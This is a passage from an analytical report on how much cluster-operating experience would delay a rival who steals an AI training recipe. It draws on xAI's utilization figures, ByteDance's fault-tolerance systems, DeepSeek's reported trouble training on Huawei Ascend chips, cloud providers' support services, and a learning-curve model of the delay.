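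The 11% is hard to interpret because The Information attributes low utilization partly to pauses between experiments, when researchers study results and decide what to do next. If the memo averaged over idle chips, the figure reflects scheduling as much as the quality of xAI's software. Another report, a gentic.news summary of a SemiAnalysis post, points to the software. It says that xAI's training code got less than 10% utilization and that the company has replaced it. The old code used JAX, a programming library for AI chips, and NVIDIA's JAX team had concentrated on xAI for two years. If that is right, the code was still inefficient three years after the company began, despite experienced founders and close attention from the supplier. Both reports are second-hand and may rest on the same internal figures.

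NVIDIA's own figures for Colossus look much better, but they measure network performance. NVIDIA says the network maintained 95% data throughput, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. A fast network shortens the wait while chips exchange gradients, but it doesn't reduce delays caused by slow code or a faulty neighbouring chip.

Mixing generations of chips could also have wasted capacity. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the mixture in the first Colossus made it inefficient for training Grok, and that xAI rented it to Anthropic for this reason. If a GB200 is 2.7 times as fast as an H100, as Meta's figures suggest, and both get the same amount of work, the GB200 sits idle for about 63% of each step. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but they have to write software that keeps the load balanced. The mixture can't be the whole reason for the rental, because Anthropic's contract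 also covers capacity at Colossus 2.

SpaceX describes the arrangement as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than four times the revenue of SpaceX's whole AI business in 2025. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Money spent on surplus chips therefore need not be wasted, but the deals also suggest that xAI learned to build clusters faster than it learned to fill them with useful training. The Innovation Attorney notes that the prospectus gives no utilization rate, so investors could not check how much of the capacity was in use.

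### Spending, departures and a model still to come

SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 and spent another $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings. It spent another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, about $86 million a day. These figures include the social network X and the cost of serving models to users, so they cover more than the cost of learning to train models. But a company spending this much can afford to repeat a failed training run or let an inefficient one continue.

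xAI has not published a count of failures like Meta's, or an account of a difficult run like OpenAI's. The nearest thing to evidence of a delay concerns Grok 5. In May 2026 SpaceX said it was training the model at Colossus 2, and by late November it had released only further versions of Grok 4. That could mean trouble with the run, a very large model, or a decision to put the chips to other uses.

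All eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI by the end of March 2026, and the company went through layoffs and two reorganizations that spring. It still finished Grok 4.5 by July, which suggests that much of its operating experience had passed from the founders to other staff, tools and suppliers. This inference is weak because SpaceX developed Grok 4.5 with the coding company Cursor, whose staff brought their own experience.

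### What the example means for a thief

xAI provides strong evidence against experience as a lasting barrier. Under favourable conditions, a company with no track record of its own went from its founding to Grok 3, a model near the frontier, in 23 months, and it spent about half a year of that time using its large cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the view that operating such a cluster takes a decade of accumulated practice.

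xAI's speed is much weaker evidence that a company can do without experience. xAI hired experienced people, worked closely with a more experienced supplier, and could use extra chips where its own skill fell short. It is also a single case that stands out because it succeeded, and other well-funded companies may have tried something similar and failed with less attention.

A thief under US export controls, which limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, would have the recipe but would lack most of these advantages. He could not openly order 100,000 current chips or have NVIDIA's engineers help install them. With 10,000 chips, he would need nearly three months to run as many chip-hours as Llama 3 took, compared with nine days for the first Colossus. He would also need to use his chips more efficiently than xAI did, since 50,000 chips at 11% utilization do the work of fewer than 14,000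 at 40%. Stolen training code might help him most with efficiency, if it was written for chips like his.

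## Chinese developers: ByteDance's clusters and DeepSeek on Huawei chips

A company that can't buy the newest Nvidia chips may still have years of practice on older ones. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was training language models on a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by September 2023, a year before xAI announced that Colossus was running. High-Flyer, the trading firm behind the AI developer DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-Flyer had long worked on data-centre engineering because trading firms can profit from being slightly faster than their rivals. Companies like these would already have a good deal of operating experience if they tried to use a stolen training recipe.

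### ByteDance's record on Nvidia chips

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's training system. In a test on 12,288 GPUs, the system trained a model with 175 billion weights at 55.2% of the chips' theoretical computing speed. Nvidia's widely used free program, Megatron-LM, reached 41.2%. xAI reportedly managed about 11% on the same measure, though with different chips and models. In a smaller test that added ByteDance's improvements one at a time, about half the gain came from changing the model and processing more text in each step, rather than from better use of the machines.

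Jiang and colleagues also report on a production run that used more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks and restarted over 100 times. Each machine regularly sent a status message, called a heartbeat, to a central program. If a message reported an error or failed to arrive, the program paused the job and ran self-tests on every machine. It then replaced the faulty machines and resumed from the last checkpoint. The system handled more than 90% of faults without an engineer, and effective training time stayed above 90%, as in Meta's Llama 3 run.

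Other problems took longer to understand. ByteDance's training jobs gradually slowed down, although the calculations in each step took no longer than before. Engineers found that some chips started exchanging gradients later than others, and that the delays grew during training. They traced the delays to details of the code, such as when each machine's software cleared unused memory. A written recipe could include the fix in a line or two, but a company that had trained only on a few hundred chips might never have noticed the problem.

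*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a later system that achieved up to 97% effective training time in a three-month run on 9,600 newer GPUs. Over three months, ByteRobust also identified 38,236 explicit failures, which gave a clear sign such as an error message, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as a job that stopped making progress without reporting anything. Those totals come from 778,135 training jobs across ByteDance's platform, so they are a poor guide to how often a single large run fails.

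The paper lists 175 incidents in the 9,600-GPU run, including 20 deliberate stops to change code or data. The other 155 average about one per 134,000 chip-hours, a longer interval than any Meta has published. The true interval may be shorter, because the list covers only incidents that ByteRobust resolved.

Comparing two of ByteDance's own runs is safer. The company also spent a month on the same cluster training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. That run had 94 unplanned incidents, or one per 74,000 chip-hours. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts training needed many custom optimizations, which made failures and restarts more likely. A new kind of model can therefore bring back some of the trouble a developer had learned to avoid, even on familiar chips.

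### How ByteRobust isolates faults

ByteRobust removes suspect machines before finding the exact cause of a failure, so that training can resume quickly. When a GPU disappears from the system, ByteRobust detects the loss within about ten seconds, removes the machine and wakes a standby machine that has already run its self-tests.

A stalled job is harder to diagnose because it produces no error message. ByteRobust checks which functions each machine's programs are running. Most healthy machines are running the same ones, so the system looks for machines that differ and removes the whole group they belong to. In a 9,600-GPU job, that usually means removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. In one case it removed six machines, and training continued without them while engineers spent several days on the tests that showed two had defective chips.

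To find a machine suspected of silent data corruption, ByteRobust can repeat part of the training on small groups of machines. In an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, it first tests them in groups of four, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. It then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both groups, so it must be the faulty one. Across 19 large jobs, only about 1% of failures required this method. Removing a machine after a routine check solved about a third, and retrying solved another 23%.

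These methods should carry over to new chips better than a list of known faults would, because they mostly compare machines with each other. Wan and colleagues say the methods are most useful soon after a company installs new hardware, when the chipmaker's diagnostic tools are still immature. Even on established hardware, Nvidia's tool caught only 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters. ByteRobust is about 40,000 lines of code, which a thief could copy, and the published paper already explains the main ideas.

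### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend

DeepSeek's best-known run used a much smaller cluster. In December 2024 it reported that it had pretrained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word fragment. DeepSeek said the loss never jumped beyond recovery and it never had to return to an earlier state of the model. Hardware could still have failed during the run. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run of that size would have had about 50 interruptions.

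After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese authorities encouraged it to switch to Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips. Olcott and Wu (2025) report in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* that DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, which means running the finished model. Even with Huawei engineers on site to help, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

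The report that DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips comes from three unnamed sources in the Financial Times, and the many later articles about the failure repeat it. Public accounts don't give the number of chips or the stage at which training failed. The Register, quoted on Slashdot, attributes the failure to unstable chips, slow links between them and immature software. But SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, a set of notes on the original article, lists these as general weaknesses compared with Nvidia's products, so they may not be DeepSeek's own diagnosis.

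Olcott and Wu's sources called the chip problems the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May. The Register also reports that DeepSeek had trouble with data labelling and restarted training on H20s, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. DeepSeek could go back to a chip family it knew well, so it may have given up on Ascend sooner than a company with no alternative would have.

### Weak chips or missing experience?

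The attempt is close to a controlled test of the value of experience with a particular chip, because DeepSeek already knew its own methods well and the main change was the hardware. But the chips were also worse in some respects, and good engineers may fail on bad hardware no matter how much they have practiced with it.

Slow links between chips are a weakness of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia's own link is more than ten times as fast as the standard one used with the 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei has since developed a faster link of its own.

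Code for Nvidia chips relies on Nvidia's libraries for basic calculations and for communication between chips. Huawei's Ascend chips have their own versions of both. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend version of a popular program for running trained models reimplements large parts of the original. The two match only partly, and how closely depends on the release. A developer that has tuned its code for Nvidia chips therefore has to redo much of that work on Ascend and find a new set of bugs.

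Huawei had already shown that its chips could train a large model. In May 2025, three months before the reports about DeepSeek, its Pangu team published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips. By Huawei's account, the model performed about as well as R1. The team used 30.0% of the chips' theoretical speed, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips, partly by rearranging how data moved between machines so that less of it crossed the slower links. A month earlier, Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) described training a dense model, which uses all its weights for every word, on the same family of chips.

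Huawei chose the shape of the newer model to suit its Ascend chips. It narrowed the options to about 10,000 designs, then used a simulator to predict how fast the chips would train each one. For the full-sized model, the simulator predicted that one pass through the calculations would take 15.5 seconds, and the real cluster took 17.2. The winning design had 61 layers (successive stages of calculation) and was 7% wider than V3, but otherwise had much the same dimensions. A design with V3's width, number of layers and number of experts was also among the best eight.

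DeepSeek therefore probably did not fail because its kind of model was unsuited to the chips, unless R2 was very different from V3. Huawei's advantage was more likely its software and its engineers' knowledge of Ascend. If so, a visiting team could not pass on enough of that knowledge in a few months. The comparison would be stronger if the two companies had used the same number and version of chips. Huawei also had a commercial reason to present its results favourably.

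### From failure to success

| Date | Developer and model | Chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | trained a model of 718 billion weights |
| August 2025 (reported) | DeepSeek, R2 | Ascend, number unknown | no successful training run |
| June 2026 | Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | over 50,000 Chinese chips, probably Ascend | trained a model of 1.6 trillion weights |
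| November 2026 | China Telecom, Xing 4 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | training of a model of 285 billion weights |
| 2027 (reported plan) | DeepSeek, V5 | Ascend 950 | not yet trained |

Inference moved to Chinese chips well before training did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used Chinese chips only for inference (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model in June on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training covers the stages after pretraining and is less demanding. As of 17 June, none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on domestic chips (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*).

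Less than two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese hardware, and The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the cluster had more than 50,000 chips. Meituan did not name the supplier but said it had used Huawei's communication library, so the chips were probably Ascends. The team behind the model had existed only since 2023.

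Meituan's model page, *LongCat-2.0*, states that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days" and covered more than 35 trillion word fragments without a rollback. Even two million accelerator-days would take 40 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan opened a preview of the model for testing on 24 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing* (2026), so pretraining must have begun by about the middle of March. A successful run was therefore under way within about seven months of the reports of DeepSeek's failure, and within about ten months of R2's planned launch.

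LongCat-2.0 used far more chips than DeepSeek would have needed on Nvidia hardware. A common rule of thumb is

calculations in pretraining = 6 × weights used per word fragment × word fragments

With 48 billion weights in use at a time, LongCat-2.0 needed about three times as many calculations as V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments. But LongCat-2.0 took at least two million chip-days, compared with about 111,000 for V3, so each of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips did roughly six times as much training per day as each of Meituan's. This ratio is uncertain, because Meituan's total may include trial runs and the formula ignores the extra calculations needed for very long texts. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster on Nvidia's chips. Still, Meituan seems to have made up for slower chips and less efficient software by using very many chips,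 as xAI did.

China Telecom's success came from long practice with Ascend. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes its laboratory's training of a 285-billion-weight model. In 2025 the laboratory had already worked on other models, the largest with more than a trillion weights, supported by sustained investment in Huawei's chips and software. Whether Meituan was the first to train a trillion-weight model on a large Chinese cluster, as it claims, therefore depends on what counts as a complete training run. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that in late November 2026 China Telecom livestreamed the training of a model on more than 8,000 Ascend chips for three days. It also reports that ByteDance has pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

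DeepSeek has taken longer to return to training on Ascend. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its core software libraries. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) presents the release as part of an exchange in which Huawei provides chips that DeepSeek can't otherwise get in sufficient numbers, and DeepSeek provides the demanding models and engineers that Huawei needs to improve its software. DeepSeek is also reportedly helping to shape Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). In December it published the code it uses to run one of its models on Ascend (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

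DeepSeek now plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). If it succeeds, at least two years will have passed between its first attempt to pretrain on Ascend and a finished model. That overestimates how long the switch had to take, because DeepSeek could train on Nvidia chips in the meantime and had little reason to hurry. Meituan's case may underestimate it, since nobody outside the company knows how long it had worked with Chinese chips before the successful run. About a year is a reasonable guess for an experienced developer switching in 2025 with the chipmaker's help, but that guess combines the histories of different companies.

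### What a recipe is worth on other chips

Ideas about model design seem to carry over best. DeepSeek developed and published two ways of reducing the memory and computation that a model needs for long texts. Huawei used one in Pangu Ultra MoE, Meituan built on the other, and China Telecom used both in Xing 4. A thief could likewise use a developer's unpublished ideas and data procedures on chips that the developer has never used.

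Some design choices need adjusting for the Ascend 910C, which is strong at multiplying matrices, the bulk of the work in training, but weaker at most other calculations and at reading from memory. China Telecom therefore gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10%. It gained another 16% by no longer dividing the model's layers into stages on different chips. A developer who copied the original design unchanged would train more slowly but could still get a working model.

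Low-level code and knowledge of particular faults are much more closely tied to one family of chips. When Meta moved to a new generation of Nvidia hardware, it lost much of its progress on reliability but could keep most of its software. A developer that moves from Nvidia to Ascend also has to replace or adapt much of its software. It will still know how to design diagnostic tools, plan a large run and investigate a strange fault.

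If a training recipe's owner cannot run it on new chips after months of work with the manufacturer's engineers, someone who steals the recipe should expect at least as much trouble on the same chips. The thief would also have to work out which parts of the recipe were essential and which merely suited the original chips. Hardware restrictions are therefore a useful complement to secrecy, although a company that can still get older or weaker Nvidia chips, as DeepSeek could, avoids much of the problem.

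A thief starting in December 2026 would be in a much better position than DeepSeek was in early 2025, because he could use DeepSeek's published Ascend code and the methods Huawei and China Telecom have described. A company that already trains large models on Ascend would benefit most. It would have little use for the stolen code that controls Nvidia chips, but it could test the stolen ideas on a cluster it already knows how to run.

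## Buying experience from cloud providers and hardware vendors

Outside help can evidently replace some of a company's own operating experience, but not all of it. Nvidia's engineers helped xAI start up a record-sized cluster within months, but Huawei's engineers could not get DeepSeek's training run to work. Cloud providers sell such help along with the use of their chips, because their staff keep the machines running. A rival with a stolen training recipe could rent a cluster from one of them, so its delay depends partly on how much experience is for sale.

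### What the provider does and what the customer does

| Task | Provider's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing chips before use | runs stress tests and removes weak machines | reports machines that are slow only in its own job |
| Network | installs and tunes the links | decides how to divide the model, and so how much the chips communicate |
| Failed machines | keeps spares and makes repairs | saves checkpoints |
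| Firmware and drivers | tests and installs new versions | chooses libraries that work with them |
| Restarts | finds healthy machines and starts the job again | writes code that can resume from a checkpoint |
| Numerical stability, data, judging the loss curve | usually none | all of it |

Access to spare machines is the simplest of these services to buy. Nanos and co-authors at SemiAnalysis report in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (2026) that the best providers hold back 2% to 6% of their machines as quick replacements. CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist providers, also stress-tests new clusters and keeps checking them for unstable links and silent data corruption.

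Firmware updates take more skill than they seem to. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes managing them for a large fleet of AI chips. The team tests each release on separate machines for several days, upgrading them and rolling them back 20 times, and then takes two weeks to install it everywhere. One update lowered the chips' power limit to keep each rack within its power budget. It passed every test of individual components but made a standard training benchmark 5% slower. The firmware team had expected and accepted the slowdown but had not told the people responsible for performance. A company with a single cluster has no spare fleet to test on and might discover such a slowdown only in the middle of a training run.

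Providers can also sell software they developed for their own training. To train its Nova models, Amazon built a system that rebuilds the failed part of a job from copies on other chips, and it now offers the system to customers. Amazon says recovery takes 1 minute 45 seconds, compared with 15 minutes from a checkpoint. SemiAnalysis confirmed the shorter time, but only on four machines. The system works only in Amazon's cloud, so a customer that moves elsewhere loses it.

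Nanos and colleagues warn that even with a good provider, customers using more than about 1,000 chips have to design their training code around hardware failures. The provider can replace a broken chip, but it usually can't tell whether a strange jump in the loss matters.

### Apertus on a Swiss supercomputer

Apertus is an openly published language model with 70 billion weights, developed by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. They trained it on Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) that also serves weather forecasting and other sciences. CSCS knew how to run large computers but had never hosted the full training of a language model at this scale. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training went.

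The core of the project took about eight months in 2025. The team prepared data and ran its first tests early in the year, then pretrained the models from March to early August, finishing with a smaller version of Apertus. It completed the later stages of training and released the models in early September. The largest model took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. Some preparation had begun in 2024, so a newcomer starting from scratch could need longer than eight months.

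Many of the faults came from pieces of software that worked separately but not together. Nvidia's driver could trigger a timing error in the Linux operating system that often crashed machines during long jobs. Linux developers had fixed the error in 2022, but the newest Linux version that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. CSCS engineers worked around it by changing the driver. In another case, the operating system left copies of files in the chips' memory, and training jobs ran out of space. CSCS began checking that at least 90% of each chip's memory was free before a job could use the chip.

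Other faults appeared only when the job grew. An error in one of Nvidia's code libraries sometimes crashed a job at startup, and at full scale it did so almost every time. During reinforcement learning, two programs on the same machine occasionally chose the same network port, which stopped the job. The chance was about 0.6% on a small system. If each of 256 machines has that chance, the probability of at least one collision is

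1 − (1 − 0.006)^256 = 79%

which is close to the 78% that CSCS reports. A team testing on one machine could easily have missed the fault, and then found it impossible to run the full job for long.

Nvidia and HPE, the company that built Alps, helped to find such faults, and one Nvidia engineer and three from HPE are among the paper's authors. In the clearest example, network communication slowed down as the job used more machines. CSCS and the two companies traced this to small control messages stuck behind heavier traffic, and changed the network software to send those messages by a faster route. Coles and colleagues call the two companies' help instrumental but don't say how long CSCS would have needed without it.

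CSCS also helped with work that customers would normally do themselves. The researchers had chosen an unusual mathematical function for their model, and it stopped the program from starting with some software versions. CSCS engineers wrote a new version of the function and then made it about 20% faster. A commercial provider might not do this for an ordinary customer, or might charge extra.

Coles and colleagues' main lesson is that stability depended more on how the operating system, drivers, network and storage worked together than on the design of the model. They also advise allowing time for accidents, since a storm had interrupted the supply of lake water that cools Alps. CSCS is now turning what it learned into tools, including tests that reject a faulty group of machines before a large job starts. The next customer on Alps will be able to use these tools without having experienced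 the original faults.

### Solar Open on new chips

Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights from the South Korean company Upstage. Its training cluster had 504 Nvidia B200 chips, 480 for training and 24 as spares. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Lablup supplied the cluster management software, and Nvidia and VAST Data looked after the chips and the storage.

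Upstage began using the B200 soon after its release, when some of the software was not ready. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), one widely used programming tool did not yet support the new version of Nvidia's software, and another component prevented the training program from compiling. Upstage modified both by hand. Gradients also became unstable when the chips processed too many word fragments in one operation, which Upstage fixed by capping the number. These repairs required people who understood the training code, which the provider does not normally write.

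Scaling up caused a separate loss of speed. When Upstage went from 16 machines to 60, throughput fell 22%, from 5,500 word fragments a second to 4,267 (apparently per chip). All the machines had been sharing one copy of the model, so they had to exchange a great deal of data over the network. Upstage divided them into six groups of ten, each with its own copy, and throughput recovered to 5,400.

With this and other changes, Upstage raised throughput on the new chips from 4,000 to 7,200. At a steady 4,000, pretraining on 19.7 trillion word fragments would have taken 119 days, compared with 66 at 7,200. Even if Upstage had rented the same chips from a better provider, it could still have lost much of that time without the improvements its own engineers found.

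Because of a storage problem, starting a job on all 60 machines took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four machines had gone well. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains that each machine's traffic looked normal, and nobody could find the cause from one organization's records. When the five organizations put their measurements on a common timeline, they saw that the machines were overwhelming the storage system with huge numbers of small, scattered requests. Upstage changed how its program divided the files, VAST Data's system got new settings, and the start-up time fell to eight minutes.

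Error codes from Nvidia's driver immediately identified the machine and time in 10 of 21 failures. The cluster also recorded 751 kinds of measurement, but none gave a consistent warning across different types of failure. Machines that slowed down without failing were harder to detect because nobody was recording the speed of each training step, so operators noticed them only by comparing one session with another. Step speed is easiest to measure inside the customer's training program, so a provider can miss a slow machine even when its own checks work as intended.

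Training stopped abnormally about every 56 hours, or once per 27,000 chip-hours. Per chip-hour, that is roughly twice as often as Llama 3, although some of the stops may have been deliberate. Each stop lost about an hour of work on average, partly because Upstage saved checkpoints only every two and a quarter hours during most of pretraining. Lablup calculated that saving every 45 minutes would have been best.

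Lablup's software could restart a failed job automatically. Its advantage was that it kept trying at night and on weekends, when a manual recovery could take as long as 53 hours. Each automatic retry was no more likely to succeed than a manual restart. Only 4 of 61 retries got training going again, compared with 13 of 104 sessions that people started. One series of retries accounts for 30 of the failures, and without it the success rate would be 13%, the same as for people. Lablup reports that the software worked much better than restarting by hand, but it counts each series of retries as one attempt, and 4 of 12 series succeeded. The software could not repair the underlying fault. In one case the retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the software licences after replacing hardware.

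### How far providers differ

SemiAnalysis rates cloud providers in its ClusterMAX series, using its own tests, documents and interviews with customers. The September 2026 edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), reviewed 77 providers and gave only 19 a medal. CoreWeave and Nebius received the top rating, Platinum. Google and Oracle received Gold, and Microsoft's Azure received Silver. Another 15 providers got a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum.

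According to the April article on costs, gold providers set up monitoring and health checks by default, keep spares ready, and let customers talk directly to engineers at any hour. Silver providers usually leave customers to set up the checks, and often depend on the server maker for repairs. Some customers of Amazon's cloud reported that tuning the network took several engineers weeks or months.

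Nanos and colleagues estimated that, in a pretraining job on 4,096 chips, failures would waste 6% of the cluster's capacity at a Gold provider, 11% at a giant cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and 21% at a Silver provider. They assumed the failure rates and repair times. They also assumed that the Gold customer uses better recovery software than the Silver one, so part of the gap comes from the customers' software rather than the providers.

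Part of the gap comes from how quickly providers notice failures. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 4,096 chips would stop about every 12 hours. Under the model's assumptions, a Silver provider takes an hour to notice a failure and a Gold provider takes 15 minutes, so the slower detection would waste about 6% of the job's time. A customer with its own good monitoring could avoid most of this loss, since ByteDance's software detects some faults within ten seconds. For a research cluster running many small jobs, the modeled loss is below 1% at any of the providers, so a good provider matters most to a customer attempting one very large run.

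Even the best providers can be slow to repair a machine. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis deliberately caused a fault in one of Nebius's racks. The system detected the fault immediately and restored the server without human help, but this took 8 hours and 40 minutes. Other racks of the same type needed someone to intervene. If a spare is ready, the customer might lose only a few minutes.

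SemiAnalysis, the commercial analyst firm behind the ClusterMAX ratings, also sells data and consulting to the industry. Its founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, one of the companies it rates. SemiAnalysis's first ClusterMAX report (2025) stated that client payments had no influence on the ratings. The ratings are relative and cover ten subjects, including price and security. Crusoe dropped from Gold in April to Bronze by September, when SemiAnalysis raised its standards, so its machines had not necessarily become less reliable.

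The ratings may be of little use for judging frontier training. By the first edition, SemiAnalysis had tested clusters of up to 1,024 chips, and many of the faults at Meta and CSCS became serious only on larger clusters.

### How experience spreads through providers

A cloud provider learns from every cluster it runs. If everything it learns on one cluster applies to the others, a provider running ten equal clusters for ten customers has ten times the experience of a customer running one alone. At a progress ratio of 80%, the provider would have 52% fewer failures per chip-hour than that customer. It would still have 34% fewer if only 30% of the experience carried over between clusters, the fraction Irwin and Klenow estimated for learning between chipmakers. The actual fraction probably depends on how similar the clusters are.

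Pooling also helps companies that train only occasionally. A developer that goes a year between large runs may forget much of what it learned, but it can use the provider's staff, who have stayed in practice by running other customers' jobs. However, much of the new experience also stays with the provider. Upstage avoided losing it by continuing with the same partner. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) again thanks Lablup for building and operating the clusters.

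Hardware and software suppliers spread experience even more widely. The network fix that CSCS made with its suppliers is now part of the standard software, and Nvidia has corrected the memory fault in a later driver. PyTorch's developers have also fixed several of the problems Upstage had on the B200. Someone who installs current versions gets these fixes without knowing about the faults. Suppliers also work on faults with cloud providers. Dell and CoreWeave, for example, are working together to diagnose bad hardware earlier (Gayton, 2026, *Dell and CoreWeave focus on AI infrastructure reliability*).

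Cloud providers also learn good practice from SemiAnalysis's ratings. While testing one provider, SemiAnalysis found that health checks delayed the start of every job by more than a minute. The provider agreed to run them on idle machines instead, as the leading providers already did. SemiAnalysis also publishes its list of expected features and encourages providers to work from it.

These spillovers make another company's incident logs less worth stealing, because a thief can buy or download many of the remedies. They are a much poorer substitute for a stolen training recipe, because a provider should not pass one customer's methods to another. But providers do hold those methods on their machines, and a break-in at one could expose several customers at once. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that the newer specialist providers had limited cybersecurity.

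### When a company can't buy the help

Few providers have supported a job at frontier scale. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis considered CoreWeave the only provider outside the giant cloud companies with experience running more than 10,000 H100s reliably. Others have probably joined it since, but Meta's troubles with 100,000 chips suggest that experience with 10,000 is not enough. Solar Open and Apertus used 480 and 4,096 chips, so they are better evidence of how providers can help a national project than of how they can help a company trying to match OpenAI.

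Some of the organizations with the most experience at the largest scale, such as Google and SpaceX, compete with their potential customers. They may rent out chips while keeping their best engineers and tools for their own models. Capacity is also scarce, so a newcomer with enough money might still have to wait. In September Nanos and colleagues wrote that the supply of GPUs had "gone to zero", and by the third quarter CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

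Governments can also forbid this help, and their rules change quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Switzerland. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. CSCS was then training Apertus on Alps, which already had its chips, but a Swiss project that still needed to buy them could not have planned with any confidence.

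Renting chips in another country has been easier than importing them. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that companies might need a licence to supply or support advanced chips used to train models for Chinese customers, if they knew that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. In January 2024 the department had proposed making US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not adopted the proposal by the middle of 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the department control remote access to chips as well as exports. The US government changed its chip rules several times in 2025, so the same access may not be lawful in December 2026.

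CSCS could repair the Apertus team's unusual function because its engineers could examine it and knew what it was for. Even where the law allows a thief to rent from a cloud provider, he would have to show outsiders any distinctive stolen method to get the same help with it, and might prefer to work on the fault alone.

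## Estimating the delay a stolen recipe leaves

A company that steals a recipe and has to find its faults alone can learn only as fast as it trains. Factory studies of forgetting can be used to calculate how long that learning would take, given some assumptions about the company and the developer it stole from. The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured retention rates or a progress ratio for an AI developer, so the retention rates come from the Liberty shipyards and the progress ratio of 80% comes from aircraft and memory chips. The calculation also starts on the day the company's cluster is ready, so it leaves out construction, which took up much of the Soviet bomb project.

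### From a retention rate to a number of months

Suppose the leader has trained at the same rate for years. Its stock has then levelled off at q ÷ (1 − r), where q is its monthly output and r is the monthly retention rate. The rival has no experience but has enough chips to match the leader's output. After t months, the rival's stock is

q × (1 + r + r^2 + … + r^(t−1)) = q × (1 − r^t) ÷ (1 − r)

Dividing this by the leader's stock leaves a simple result:

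rival's share of the leader's stock = 1 − r^t

A rival with half the leader's stock is one doubling behind. At a progress ratio of 80%, its unit cost is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 25% more than the leader's. For training, the unit cost could be the hours lost to faults in every million chip-hours. The rival gets to this point when r^t = 1/2, so

t = ln(1/2) ÷ ln(r)

If developers keep 75% of their experience each month, the rival needs about 2.4 months. If they keep 95%, it needs 13.5 months.

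Half the leader's stock is only a convenient milestone, and most of the rival's cost disadvantage disappears long before it has caught up. At 95% retention, the rival would have a quarter of the leader's stock after 5.6 months and pay 56% more per unit than the leader. It would need almost 45 months to reach nine-tenths, but by then its costs would be only 3% higher.

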